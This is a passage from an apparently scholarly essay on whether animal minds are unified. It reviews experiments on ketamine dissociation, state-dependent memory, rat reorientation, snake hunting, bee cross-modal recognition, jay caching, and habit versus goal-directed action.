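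The last possibility would divide a mind between upper and lower parts of the brain instead of left and right. In blindsight, the midbrain might then experience the target while the cortex, which controls the report, does not. The monkeys' behaviour doesn't require this explanation, because the midbrain could guide their eyes without any experience. Shiller, who is not an expert on lesion studies, is also wary of relying on the decorticate rats because neuroscientists now rarely discuss them.

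### How ketamine changes a mouse's response to pain

Psychiatrists use "dissociation" in a narrower sense, for a state in which people feel detached from their bodies, thoughts or surroundings. The drug ketamine can cause it. Vesuna and colleagues gave mice different doses of ketamine and put them on a hot plate. At 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight or more, the mice still flicked their paws but stopped licking them and stopped jumping to escape. They could still walk around, respond to things and turn themselves upright. At 13 milligrams per kilogram, the mice still flicked and licked their paws and jumped to escape.

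The researchers also recorded activity across the brain. At the higher doses, cells deep in the *retrosplenial cortex*, near the midline at the back of the brain, began to fire together in a rhythm of one to three cycles per second. Before the ketamine injection, activity in most other brain regions rose and fell with activity there. Afterward, many of these correlations weakened, but some parts of the thalamus connected to the retrosplenial cortex became more closely coordinated with it. A drug can therefore temporarily loosen the coordination between parts of a brain without cutting the connections between them.

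To find out whether the rhythm itself changes behaviour, the researchers used *optogenetics*, which makes cells sensitive to light so that light can switch them on and off. They imposed a rhythm of two cycles per second on the retrosplenial cortex without any drug. The mice kept flicking their paws but licked them less than mice whose cells were not sensitive to light. They did not lick significantly less than mice that received light at random times, so the effect on licking may not depend on the rhythm. Another test gave stronger evidence that the rhythm matters, because mice held up by their tails tried to escape less with rhythmic light than with random light.

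Ketamine also made mice interact less with an intruder, but the imposed rhythm did not, so the rhythm probably causes only part of what the drug does. The researchers also disabled a type of channel that helps cells in the retrosplenial cortex fire rhythmically. Ketamine then produced a much weaker rhythm in these mice, and they licked their paws much more than other mice on ketamine did.

The flick is poor evidence that a mouse on ketamine feels heat at all, since people with severed spinal cords also pull a leg away from harmful things they can't feel. Ketamine also relieves pain, so the mouse might feel less heat and still flick by reflex. The flick therefore doesn't show that the mouse feels the heat but doesn't mind it. A better test would be to train mice to go left if a surface is hot and right if it is warm, then give them ketamine. If they still chose correctly but didn't try to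 protect themselves, that would be stronger evidence that they perceived the heat without being bothered by it.

Vesuna and colleagues found a similar rhythm in the matching brain region of a person with epilepsy, who could describe what the state was like. The rhythm appeared before seizures, when the patient felt detached. Electrically stimulating the sites with the rhythm caused a similar feeling in 11 of 13 attempts. After one of these, the patient described being like a pilot pulled out of the chair who "could still see all the gauges". The patient also described hearing "two parts of my brain speak to each other" while a third part, which felt like "me", listened.

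The patient describes all three parts from a single point of view, so this could be one subject who feels divided rather than a divided mind. Some split-brain patients report no change, which suggests that being divided might not feel unusual.

The link between the rhythm and the feeling is also less certain than these results suggest. *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol* (2023) reports that ketamine and the anaesthetic propofol both produce the rhythm in people, but the researchers detected dissociation only after ketamine. They suggest that propofol makes people unconscious, which would hide any feeling of detachment. That may be right, but we still can't tell from the rhythm alone whether an animal is in a dissociated state. *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms* (Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas, 2021) also stresses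 how difficult it is to trace a complex psychiatric condition to one circuit.

### Memories that depend on a drug

Drugs can also affect which memories an animal can recall. In the 1960s the psychologist Donald Overton trained sedated rats to escape from a maze. When the drug wore off, they behaved as if they had never learned the way out, but they remembered it when they were drugged again. This is called *state-dependent memory*. According to *State-Dependent Memory* (Radulovic, Lee and Ortony, 2018), the first documented experiment to show it was on dogs, which lost a conditioned reflex when the muscle-paralysing drug curare wore off.

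In *Mammillary body regulates state-dependent fear by alternating cortical oscillations*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave mice electric shocks in a chamber and later put them back in it. Mice that remember the shocks freeze. Some mice received a low dose of MK-801, which also causes the retrosplenial rhythm that Vesuna's group found. Mice that received the drug only before training or only before the test froze much less than undrugged mice, but mice that received it both times froze about as much as undrugged mice. This suggests that the reduced freezing wasn't simply due to the drug damaging memory.

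When the researchers tested the same mice repeatedly, the mice showed the memory only when they were on the drug, so the memory must have survived while they were off it. The low dose did not change how much the mice moved or how they reacted to shocks, so a general effect on movement probably doesn't explain the difference. Doubling the dose prevented the mice from learning at all, which shows why the group that was drugged both times is essential.

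Perhaps the drug's effects just remind the animal of what it learned. Overton's rats could learn to turn one way when drugged and the other way when sober, which suggests that they used the drug's effects as a signal. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that the drug itself is not necessary. Mice trained on MK-801 also remembered the shocks without the drug when the researchers silenced the mammillary body, a small structure deep in the brain. Both treatments increased slow rhythms in the cortex, and imposing such a rhythm with light also helped mice to remember. But a mouse might notice the slow rhythm's effects and use those as a reminder, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

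Jelena Radulovic's laboratory reported in 2015 that gaboxadol, a drug that increases inhibition in the brain, can also make a mouse's fear of a place state-dependent. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex normally makes fear memories of a place harder to retrieve, but it made those formed on gaboxadol easier to retrieve. The drug had apparently made the mice store or find the memory by a different route. Gaboxadol did not affect the mice's fear of a tone that had come before a shock.

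That last result counts against treating the drugged mouse and the sober mouse as two learners with separate memories. After the change of state, the mouse can still use some of what it learned, much as a pigeon looking with one eye can use some of what it learned with the other. The drugged and sober states also occur at different times, so the division between them doesn't show that the mouse has two streams of experience at once.

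State-dependent memory is common in people too. Radulovic and colleagues retell John Locke's story of a man who learned to dance in a room containing a trunk and could then dance well only when a similar trunk was present. His dependence on the trunk does not suggest that he had a second mind. They also describe divers who learned word lists under water and recalled more words there than on land. *Post Traumatic Stress Disorder and Substance Use Disorder as Two Pathologies* (2019) reports that a change of state usually disrupts memory only moderately, though it can cause complete amnesia.

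### The comparison with human dissociative amnesia

People with *dissociative amnesia* can't recall important events, often traumatic ones. Radulovic and colleagues suggest that some of these memories may be state-dependent. They describe a 60-year-old man who had helped his granddaughter and sister-in-law escape from a house fire 15 years earlier. He could not readily recall the details, though his family confirmed what had happened. He began having nightmares and flashbacks around the time he stopped taking the sedative clonazepam, and he regained access to the memory during therapy. Withdrawal from clonazepam usually makes the brain more excitable, which might have brought his brain closer to its state during the fire. But he also had epilepsy, damage from a stroke and a long psychiatric history, so this one case supports the theory only weakly.

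The comparison with mice fails in several ways. A mouse that freezes is using information about a place, but we can't tell whether it relives the shock, and losing the ability to relive past events is central to dissociative amnesia. Researchers make a mouse's memory inaccessible with a drug, whereas the human cases usually follow extreme stress. In 2018 researchers had no validated way to produce state-dependent memory in animals through stress alone. Some people with dissociative amnesia also forget who they are, and nothing in a mouse's fear of a chamber corresponds to that.

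Psychologists also disagree about whether dissociative amnesia exists as a distinct condition. Sceptics argue that people may have forgotten the event in the ordinary way, never formed a memory of it, or acquired a false memory later. Researchers know that a mouse received the shocks, and they can bring the memory back by giving the drug again. Few people who seem to have recovered a memory have comparable evidence of what happened, and nobody knows which state, if any, would bring the memory back in people who haven't recovered it.

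## Whether undamaged animals combine what they know

Brain damage can separate abilities that an animal normally uses together, but it doesn't show how much information those abilities share in a healthy animal. Some psychologists think that even an undamaged mind consists partly of specialised processes that cannot use each other's information. If they are right, a healthy animal should sometimes fail a task even though it has noticed and remembered everything it needs.

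### Modules and what they leave out

The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed this idea in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In his sense, a *module* handles one kind of information, runs quickly and automatically, and depends on its own brain circuits, so damage to them causes a characteristic pattern of failure. Fodor thought its most important property was *encapsulation*, meaning that a module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind, however relevant. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, and they still look unequal after we measure them.

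A mind with modules can still be integrated. Fodor thought that people's beliefs and decisions draw on the results of all their modules, which is why someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't believe they differ in length. An encapsulated process limits an animal's access unity only if it controls what the animal does and nothing else corrects it.

Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, argued that young children and at least some adult mammals have a module of this kind for working out which way they are facing. Spelke and her colleagues later suggested that people overcome its limits through language. An adult can think of a place as "left of the blue wall", a phrase that joins a direction to a colour. If so, an animal without language should be unable to join the two, even if it can use each one separately.

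### Rats that dig at the wrong end of a box

The main evidence came from experiments that Ken Cheng published in 1986. He let a rat find a dish of sweet cereal in a rectangular box, 120 centimetres by 60, and took the rat out once it had eaten a few pieces. A little over a minute later, he put it in an identical box with cereal buried in the same place. He turned the boxes and moved the rat in the dark, so that it would have to get its bearings from the box itself. One long wall was white and the other walls were black. The panels in the four corners differed in brightness, texture and smell.

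According to Margules and Gallistel (1988), in *Heading in the rat*, about 80% of the rats' digs were at places that fitted the shape of the box, but roughly half of these were at the wrong end. Suppose the food is *x* centimetres from one short wall and *y* from one long wall. Turning the box through half a circle moves that place to

(120 − *x*, 60 − *y*),

so food at (30, 10) has a double at (90, 50). A rat facing the nearest short wall from either place has the nearest long wall on the same side and at the same distance. It can't tell the two places apart by the shape of the box, but the white wall would have shown it which was which.

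In this task, Cheng moved the food to a new random place on every trial, though people often describe the experiment as if the food were always in one corner. Cheng and Newcombe explain in *Geometry, Features, and Orientation in Vertebrate Animals* that when he kept it in one corner, the rats learned to prefer that corner to the one diagonally opposite. They still went to the opposite corner more often than chance errors would explain.

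The rats had noticed the panels, because when the food was in front of the same panel from trial to trial, they used that panel to find it. Cheng then removed this panel and the one diagonally opposite. The rats could still have used the two remaining panels to tell one end of the box from the other, but they went to the wrong end half the time. They could use a panel to find the food but apparently not to work out which way they were facing.

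Perhaps the rats had learned not to trust the panels. If a rat is wrong about its heading half the time, the panels will seem to be in the wrong corners half the time. Margules and Gallistel therefore let some rats use the boxes in a well-lit room first, where they could see that the panels did not move. While the box stood in its usual place in that room, the rats dug in the right place 79% of the time and at its double 4%.

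For the final test, Margules and Gallistel covered the box, darkened the room and kept each rat in a slowly turning cage during the delay. In 150 trials, five rats dug 53 times at the right place and 47 times at the place diagonally opposite. One rat ate its cereal beside a black panel, then ran to the diagonally opposite white panel and dug there. The two rats that had already seen the panels stay in place did not reliably choose the right end either. Two animals are too few to show that such experience never helps, but distrust of the panels now looks like a poor explanation for the errors.

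Relying on shape may make sense outdoors, because snow can change a hillside's colour overnight and new scents can cover old ones, but the hillside keeps its shape. Natural selection could therefore favour relying on shape even if animals have no module that excludes other information.

### What language adds

Hermer and Spelke gave 16 students a similar problem. Each student watched an experimenter hide some keys in a corner of a small rectangular room, then closed their eyes and turned around at least ten times. When all the walls were white, eight students first searched the correct corner and seven the corner diagonally opposite. When one short wall was blue, 14 went straight to the correct corner, and nobody made a mistake on the next two trials. Children aged 18 to 24 months used the shape of the room but not the blue wall.

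Adults also stop using the coloured wall when they have to repeat someone else's speech during the task, as expected if language joins the two kinds of information. But repeating speech also takes attention. Room size matters too, which is harder to explain by language, because children of the same age should have about the same command of language in either room. Cheng and Newcombe report that four-year-olds in a small room chose the correct corner 35% of the time and the opposite corner 41%. In a larger room, the figures were 57% and 23%.

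Animals without language can also solve the problem. In one experiment, fish had to leave a rectangular tank through one of four corner doors to rejoin their companions. When one wall was blue, they mostly chose the correct door, and they still used the shape of the tank after the experimenters removed the blue. Trained chicks and pigeons also use both kinds of information. Rhesus monkeys ignored small coloured features, but when a whole short wall was a different colour, they chose the right corner more often than the opposite corner.

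Most of these animals trained with the goal in one corner. A fish could therefore have learned to go to the left end of the blue wall without using the shape of the tank. This would still count against the idea that only language can join a direction to a colour, but it wouldn't show that information about colour had reached a system that processes shape.

### Using two cues without combining them

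In *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features*, Lee, Austen and colleagues (2020) gave rats and chicks little training and moved the goal between corners. They first used a square arena with one striped wall. When the food had been beside the stripes, the rats spent 72% of their time in the two striped corners, but they didn't distinguish the left one from the right. The chicks ignored the stripes.

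The researchers then put the striped wall in a rectangular arena, where shape and stripes each fitted two corners:

| Corner | Fits the shape | Fits the stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct corner | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonally opposite | Yes | No |
| Other end of the same short wall | No | Yes |
| Remaining corner | No | No |

The nine rats now tended to prefer the correct corner to its diagonal opposite. The stripes alone probably don't explain this, since other rats had failed to tell the two ends of the striped wall apart in the square arena. The chicks again used only the shape.

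This is good evidence against a module that completely controls where a disoriented rat goes. But a rat could prefer the correct corner without ever combining the two cues. Suppose it follows the shape for a proportion *a* of the time, follows the stripes for a proportion *b*, and otherwise wanders at random. Its share of time in the correct corner is

*a*/2 + *b*/2 + (1 − *a* − *b*)/4,

which can't be more than one half. The rat that ranked fifth of the nine spent 36% of its time in the correct corner, 24% in the opposite one, 27% in the other corner that fitted the stripes and 13% in the last. A rat that followed the shape 22% of the time and the stripes 28% would be expected to score 37.5%, 23.5%, 26.5% and 12.5%, which is very close.

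That rat may therefore have switched between the cues instead of using them together. Ruling this out would require an animal that can't tell the two ends of the wall apart to choose the correct corner clearly more than half the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that separate processes handle shape and features, and that the animal's choice depends on how much weight each gets. Lee and Spelke (2010) also defend a separate system for shape, even though rats can learn to use other features.

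Whether an animal uses a feature also depends on the task. The chicks that ignored the stripes could see them, since chicks trained with food near the stripes spent 92% of a later test on that side. Rats looking for a reward in a dry rectangular arena systematically confused diagonally opposite corners, but rats swimming in the same arena when it was filled with water did not. If there were a complete barrier between shape and all other information, rats should make these errors in both conditions.

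Chicks may be able to combine the shape of a room with features such as colour entirely within the right hemisphere. Chicks using only the left eye, which sends its signals mainly to the right hemisphere, could find a corner by the room's shape or by its features. Chicks using only the right eye could use the features but had trouble with the shape. If a chick with both eyes open combined the two, we would therefore learn little about how well its hemispheres communicate.

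### Explanations without a module

Simpler processes can also make an animal choose two diagonal corners. Cheng and Newcombe describe simulated robots that Stefano Nolfi evolved to solve a version of Cheng's task. One starts in the middle of the box and veers left until it meets a wall, then turns left and follows the wall to a corner. If it veers by the right amount, it usually ends up in the correct corner or the one diagonally opposite. The robot has no memory and no map, so choosing these corners doesn't prove that an animal has represented the box's shape.

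Miller and Shettleworth (2007) explain many of the findings by ordinary learning, using the Rescorla–Wagner rule. On this rule, an animal learns from the difference between what it expected and what it got:

Δ*V* = *k*(λ − *V*total).

Here Δ*V* is the change in how strongly one cue predicts food, *k* is the speed of learning, λ is the value of the outcome, and *V*total is what the animal expected from all the cues present. If a rat goes to the diagonally opposite corner and finds nothing, the shape loses some of its value as a predictor, but the panel doesn't, because it is only at the correct corner. Over many trials, the rat should come to rely more on the panel.

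Both explanations work best when the goal stays in one corner, so they don't readily explain why Cheng's rats relied on shape when the food was somewhere new each time. Another proposal is that the rat remembers the view from the food and moves until its current view matches. The long edges of the walls would make the views from the two ends similar, even if a panel looked different. But Lee and colleagues point out that matching the whole view should have let their rats tell the left striped corner from the right one.

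Cheng and Newcombe also warn that nearly all the animals in these experiments had lived in box-shaped spaces. The animals' reliance on room shape could partly reflect how they grew up.

### The snake and its mouse

Dennett cited snakes as evidence that an animal may have no single perceiver. Gärdenfors (1995) describes the example in more detail in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*. The snake aims its strike at a mouse by sight or heat. It then follows the mouse by smell, even if the mouse has died in front of its eyes. Finally, it finds the mouse's head by touch alone so that it can swallow the mouse. Gärdenfors concludes that the snake has no central representation of a mouse, whereas a cat waiting at a mousehole does.

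He takes the example from a 1993 paper by the ethologist Sverre Sjölander and describes no experiment. The experiments in a review of snakes' senses and cognition (Tadić 2023, *Snakes*) suggest that the senses are much less cleanly divided. In rattlesnakes and other snakes that can sense heat, the optic tectum combines signals from the eyes and the heat-sensing organs. According to Washington State University's account of its research, rattlesnakes can also switch between sight and heat without striking significantly less well.

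Smell also matters before and after the chase. Snakes pick up chemicals with the tongue and detect them with the *vomeronasal organ*, near the nose. When researchers blocked the ducts to this organ, prairie rattlesnakes did not attack, and northern Pacific rattlesnakes struck less often and did not follow trails or swallow prey. Swallowing therefore can't depend on touch alone, although smell might only trigger it while touch guides the movements.

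Information also passes from one stage of the hunt to the next. During the strike, a rattlesnake forms what Tadić calls a chemical search image of its prey, which it then uses to follow the trail. The snake keeps information about the particular animal it bit, whereas it would need only a signal to start tracking if one sense simply took over when another finished.

Using the senses in a fixed order would be weak evidence for separate representations in any case. Someone may find a light switch by sight and then press it by touch, but we don't infer that they have two unconnected ideas of the switch. A venomous snake also has a good reason to rely on smell after it strikes, because a mouse in plain view may not be the one the snake bit, and a healthy mouse can bite back.

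Some snakes also change which senses they use to hunt. On Carnac Island, off Western Australia, seabirds defending their chicks have blinded some tiger snakes. Most of the blind snakes stay in good condition by eating chicks in their burrows, probably finding them by smell. In the laboratory, blindfolded tiger snakes had trouble catching moving prey, so smell can replace sight for some kinds of hunting but not all.

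Researchers could test whether a snake's senses are separate by teaching it that a light shows which way its prey has gone. If the snake learned to follow the light before a strike but could never use it afterwards, that would mean sight was unavailable for tracking, rather than just a lower priority.

Two senses can also contribute to one response without the animal recognising a single object. *Response of leopard geckos (Eublepharis macularius) towards a multimodal cue* reports that the geckos flicked their tongues about 6.7 times on average in the control condition, 9.8 times when they could only see or only smell a snake, and 13.2 times when they could do both. Only the last figure was significantly higher than the control. But each sense alone added about 3.1 flicks, and twice that would bring the total to 12.9. The response to both cues is therefore what one would expect if sight and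 smell each made a small, separate contribution.

### Recognising by touch what one has seen

Gärdenfors treats the ability to coordinate information between senses as a sign of a central representation. By this standard, bumblebees do better than the snake he discusses. Cwyn Solvi, Selene Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Lars Chittka (2020) taught bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by pairing one shape with sugar water and the other with a bitter liquid. Some bees learned in the light, where they could see the shapes through a clear barrier but not touch them. Others learned in the dark, by touch alone.

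The researchers then tested each bee with the other sense. Bees that had only seen the shapes could tell them apart by touch in the dark, and bees that had only touched them could tell them apart by sight. Both groups spent more time at the shape that had come with sugar.

The bees may have learned something simple, such as that the object with edges was the good one, without forming a full mental image of a cube. But even this has to be available to both senses, so the result is strong evidence of access unity. It doesn't show that a bee would experience the look and the feel of a cube together.

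If the bees had failed, the result would have been harder to interpret. In 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five children in India who had just gained useful sight through surgery. The children could match objects by sight or by touch, but at first they could barely recognise by sight an object they had only felt. They improved within days. Their early failure doesn't suggest that their minds were divided, because they had yet to learn how what they saw corresponded to what they felt. The bees might already have learned this from ordinary life.

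### What a jay stored, where and when

An animal can also combine several facts about one event. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson studied how scrub-jays recover food they have hidden. The birds prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Each jay hid worms in one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts in the other, five days apart. It could search for both a few hours after hiding the second food, so the worms were either fresh or about five days old.

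Jays that had learned that old worms go bad searched mainly for worms when the worms were fresh and for peanuts when they weren't. Other jays had always found fresh worms, because the experimenters had replaced the old ones. These birds still searched for worms after five days, so the first group had not forgotten where the worms were. The experimenters removed the food before the tests, so the jays couldn't find it by smell.

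To choose correctly, a jay must have a memory that connects each food with where and when the jay hid it. If the jay remembered only that it had hidden worms and peanuts, that it had used both the left and right sides, and that it had hidden food five days ago and again today, it would have to guess.

This is often cited as evidence of *episodic memory*, which lets people recall particular events from their own lives. Crystal (2018), in *Animal Models of Episodic Memory*, argues that a test must show that the animal retrieves a memory of the specific earlier event when it makes its choice, and must rule out other explanations. For example, a jay that doesn't know when it hid the worms might still avoid them because its memory of hiding them feels weak. Even then, it would need to connect that weakness with the right food and place, so the evidence that the jay combines information is stronger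 than the evidence that it relives the event.

Jays also use what they hear when looking for another bird's stores. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes Eurasian jays that listened to another jay hide food in noisy gravel or quiet sand. After hearing it use the gravel, they searched the gravel more. They may have recognised the sound of gravel or just remembered where the noise came from, but either way, what they heard guided their later search.

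### Weighing sweetness against cold

Rats in research by Márta Balaskó and Michel Cabanac (1998) put up with cold to get sweeter drinks, which required weighing a benefit against a drawback. Birch and colleagues interpret such trade-offs as evidence that an animal has a *common currency*, a single scale on which it values different things. They report similar results for iguanas and hermit crabs. Hardly anyone has tested this in crows and their relatives under controlled conditions.

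A trade-off could also happen without a common currency, just as two separate signals could make a monkey hesitate. If one process drew the rat towards the drink and another drove it away from the cold, more sugar would strengthen the first process, and the rat would tolerate more cold.

Even bacteria make trade-offs of this kind. In 1974, Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso simultaneously exposed the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to chemicals that attract it and chemicals that repel it. The direction the bacteria moved depended on the strength of each. Few people would infer from this that a bacterium has a unified mind, so a rat's trade-off alone can't show that a rat has one.

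A common currency makes the stricter prediction that an animal's trade-offs will be consistent with one another. Suppose a rat will accept at most one degree more cold for a certain amount of extra sugar, and at most one degree more cold to avoid climbing a certain barrier. It should then be just about willing to climb that barrier for the same extra sugar. Separate rules for each pair of options would not guarantee this. Consistent choices across many such combinations would make it more plausible that a single evaluation guided them.

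### Whether clever animals have more unified minds

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this pattern with a *general factor*, or *g*. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed evidence that some other animals show the same pattern. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003), for example, found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in mice's performance across five learning tasks.

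This might seem to show that one general process does much of an animal's thinking. But a general factor describes differences between animals, while unity concerns what happens within one of them. Suppose that an animal's score on each test is the sum of a general part, *g*, and an independent part, *e*, that varies equally on every test. The correlation between any two tests is then

*r* = var(*g*) / [var(*g*) + var(*e*)],

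where var means how much a quantity varies between animals. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the abilities behind the two tests exchange any information.

Whether test scores correlate across animals doesn't show whether each animal combines what it knows. If someone tested many two-headed snakes, the healthier snakes would probably have two quick heads and the sicker ones two slow heads. The scores of the left and right heads would then correlate, even though each head had its own brain. Conversely, if every mouse in a colony had the same general ability, *g* would not vary and the correlation would be zero, however well each mouse combined what it knew.

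A general factor would tell us more about unity if it came from a process that many abilities share. In 2010, Kenneth Light, Matzel and colleagues gave mice training that placed heavy demands on *working memory*, which holds information while an animal uses it. The mice then did better on a range of other learning tasks. This suggests that the tasks depend on something shared within each mouse, though the training may also have made the mice generally calmer or more attentive. If the tasks share a limited working memory, giving a mouse more to remember in one task should make it worse at another it is doing at the same time.

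## Conflicts between impulse, habit and goal

An animal that combines everything it knows may still have more than one process for turning that knowledge into action. One process might repeat whatever has worked before, while another predicts an action's outcome. If an animal's mind is undifferentiated, as Werner thought simple minds were, experimenters should never find two such processes prompting different actions in the same situation. They should also be unable to disable one process and leave the other controlling behavior.

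Hesitation isn't enough to refute this hypothesis, because a single process could make an animal hesitate by rating two actions equally. It is much harder to explain with one process why disabling one part of the brain makes an animal switch actions while disabling another doesn't.

### What a rat knows about a lever

*Outcome devaluation* is a way to find out whether an animal is acting for the sake of a particular result. It has three steps:

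1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats some pellets, and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After this has happened several times, the rat eats fewer of the pellets.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

No pellets arrive in the last step, so to press less, the rat has to combine two memories, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. A rat that had only learned to press whenever it saw the lever would press as much as before. If pellets did arrive, the rat could learn during that step that pressing now brings something nasty.

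Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, also gave their rats a second food, which arrived whether or not they pressed. They then made one group averse to the food it had worked for and a control group averse to the free food. The first group pressed less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

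This result counts against the rigidity that the undifferentiated hypothesis predicts, because the rats used what they had learned about the pellets in one situation to decide what to do in another. It does not refute the hypothesis on its own, because the rats' desire for the food and their lever pressing declined together.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes Adams's discovery that after extensive training, making the food unwanted no longer reduces pressing. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a *habit*, and they call pressing that depends on the value of the result *goal-directed*. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that researchers have replicated the finding many times in animals and people.

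Dickinson, however, argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. This can happen after long training, when the animal presses at a steady rate, but also after short training if pressing more brings little extra food. The amount of training itself may therefore not determine whether a habit forms.

Later results fit this fairly well. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats got alcohol after every three presses on average, so pressing faster always earned more alcohol. They were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. But *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats became insensitive within six sessions when the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial. Perhaps the lever's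 arrival became a strong cue to press.

Even without a habit, a rat may apply new knowledge to one action and not to another. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, they made half the rats ill immediately and the other half six hours later, which was too late to put those rats off the sugar.

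The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action but not the second. Balleine and colleagues think that the expectation of nearby food directly drives the last action, while earlier actions depend on how good the food was when the rat last tasted it. If so, a healthy rat can lack full access to what it knows about a food until it tastes the food again.

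### Separating habits from goals in the brain

Overtrained rats might have only one process, which gradually becomes less sensitive to the outcome. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) tested this by damaging one of two neighbouring regions in the rat's prefrontal cortex, the *prelimbic* or the *infralimbic*. Rats with prelimbic damage kept pressing for devalued food even after moderate training. Rats with infralimbic damage still pressed less once the food was devalued, even after training that made other rats' pressing habitual.

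This is a double dissociation, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* concludes that goal-directed behaviour depends on the prelimbic region, while the infralimbic region lets habits override it. A general learning impairment is an unlikely explanation, because in *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats with damage to either part of the striatum learned a sequence of actions as well as other rats did.

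If the infralimbic region is missing throughout training, though, the habit may never form, leaving nothing for goal-directed behaviour to compete with. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, avoided this problem by using light to silence the region in mice that already had a habit, and only at the moment of each press. The mice became sensitive again to a change in the relation between pressing and reward. They may have been learning something new during the test instead of recovering old knowledge, but in either case the habit had been keeping them from adjusting.

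Researchers are less sure how far this division extends beyond rodents, because they have not agreed on which part of the monkey or human brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex.

### Two memories of the same maze

The clearest case of two processes prompting different actions comes from a cross-shaped maze. Goodman (2021) explains in *Place vs. Response Learning* that psychologists first used it to settle a dispute between Edward Tolman, who thought rats learn where things are, and Clark Hull, who thought they learn which movements to make.

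Suppose a rat always starts from the bottom of the cross and finds food in the left arm. The experimenter then starts it from the top. If the rat goes by place, it will turn right, into the arm where it found food before. If it goes by movement, it will turn left, into the opposite arm.

Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) trained rats this way and then used a local anaesthetic to temporarily silence either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum.

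| Stage of training | No area silenced | Hippocampus silenced | Caudate silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Most go to the old place | No clear preference | Most go to the old place |
| Late | Most make the old turn | Most make the old turn | Most go to the old place |

The result in the bottom right of the table is the most important. Rats that would otherwise have made the practised turn went to the correct place when the drug silenced the caudate. They must have still remembered the place after that memory had stopped determining what they did. The drug wears off quickly, so the brain had little time to reorganise in the way it can after permanent damage.

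Other studies show that these two memory systems overlap. In *Hippocampal development and the dissociation of cognitive-spatial mapping from motor performance*, rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Damage to the caudate and a neighbouring area slowed them severely, while cutting a major bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus slowed them only mildly. *Relative contributions of CA3 and medial entorhinal cortex to memory in rats* reports that damage to one part of the hippocampus made rats worse at walking to a visible cue, which was supposed to be a task for the habit system. Many tasks probably use both systems, so the two systems are unlikely to be modules with no access to each other's information.

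Practice doesn't always make the movement system dominant. According to Goodman, which system dominates also depends on what the rat can see around the maze and how emotionally aroused it is. Each system is a way of remembering how to get food, so neither looks much like an impulse or self-control.

### Trained animals that stop working for food

An inherited response that makes an animal lose food is a better candidate for an impulse. Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertisements, came across many such cases. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. A pig usually had to deposit four or five coins to get food. At first it worked quickly, but over weeks or months it began to drop the coins, push them along with its snout and toss them in the air, and making it hungrier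 did not help. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins two metres, and didn't get enough to eat in a day.

A raccoon had a similar problem. It learned to put one coin in a box, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, as raccoons do when they clean a crayfish. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*, because the animals' learned behaviour gave way to their species' normal methods of getting food.

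If the pigs' minds had only one way of responding to a coin, it would be hard to explain why they first carried coins quickly and later rooted at them. But the Brelands' account is a set of anecdotes chosen from 14 years of work, without control groups. They also didn't test whether the pigs still expected food for depositing coins.

Because coins regularly came before food, the pigs may have learned to treat them as food. If so, the conflict was not between instinct and learning, either. Something similar happens in rats when the arrival of a lever signals food that they will get whatever they do. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that with long training, rats that used to go to the food cup shifted towards approaching the lever, but their combined approaches to the lever and cup still depended on whether they currently wanted the food.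 An inherited, wasteful response can therefore still depend on the animal's needs.

### Chicks that chase their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, created a situation in which walking towards food made it recede. A machine tracked a hungry chick in a narrow alley and moved a food cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If the cup was a distance *g* away and the chick walked a distance *s* towards it, the gap became

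*g* + 2*s* − *s* = *g* + *s*.

The chick could reach the food only by walking away from it, which made the cup follow and catch up. For 20 control chicks, the cup moved away only half as far as they walked towards it. The gap therefore shrank by half the distance they walked, and they could reach the food by walking further than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial. For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved. For the other half, everything the chick could see moved with the cup.

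| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |
| Everything visible | 22% | 94% |

When Hershberger switched the machine off, chicks in every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so those that had failed with it on could still walk to food normally.
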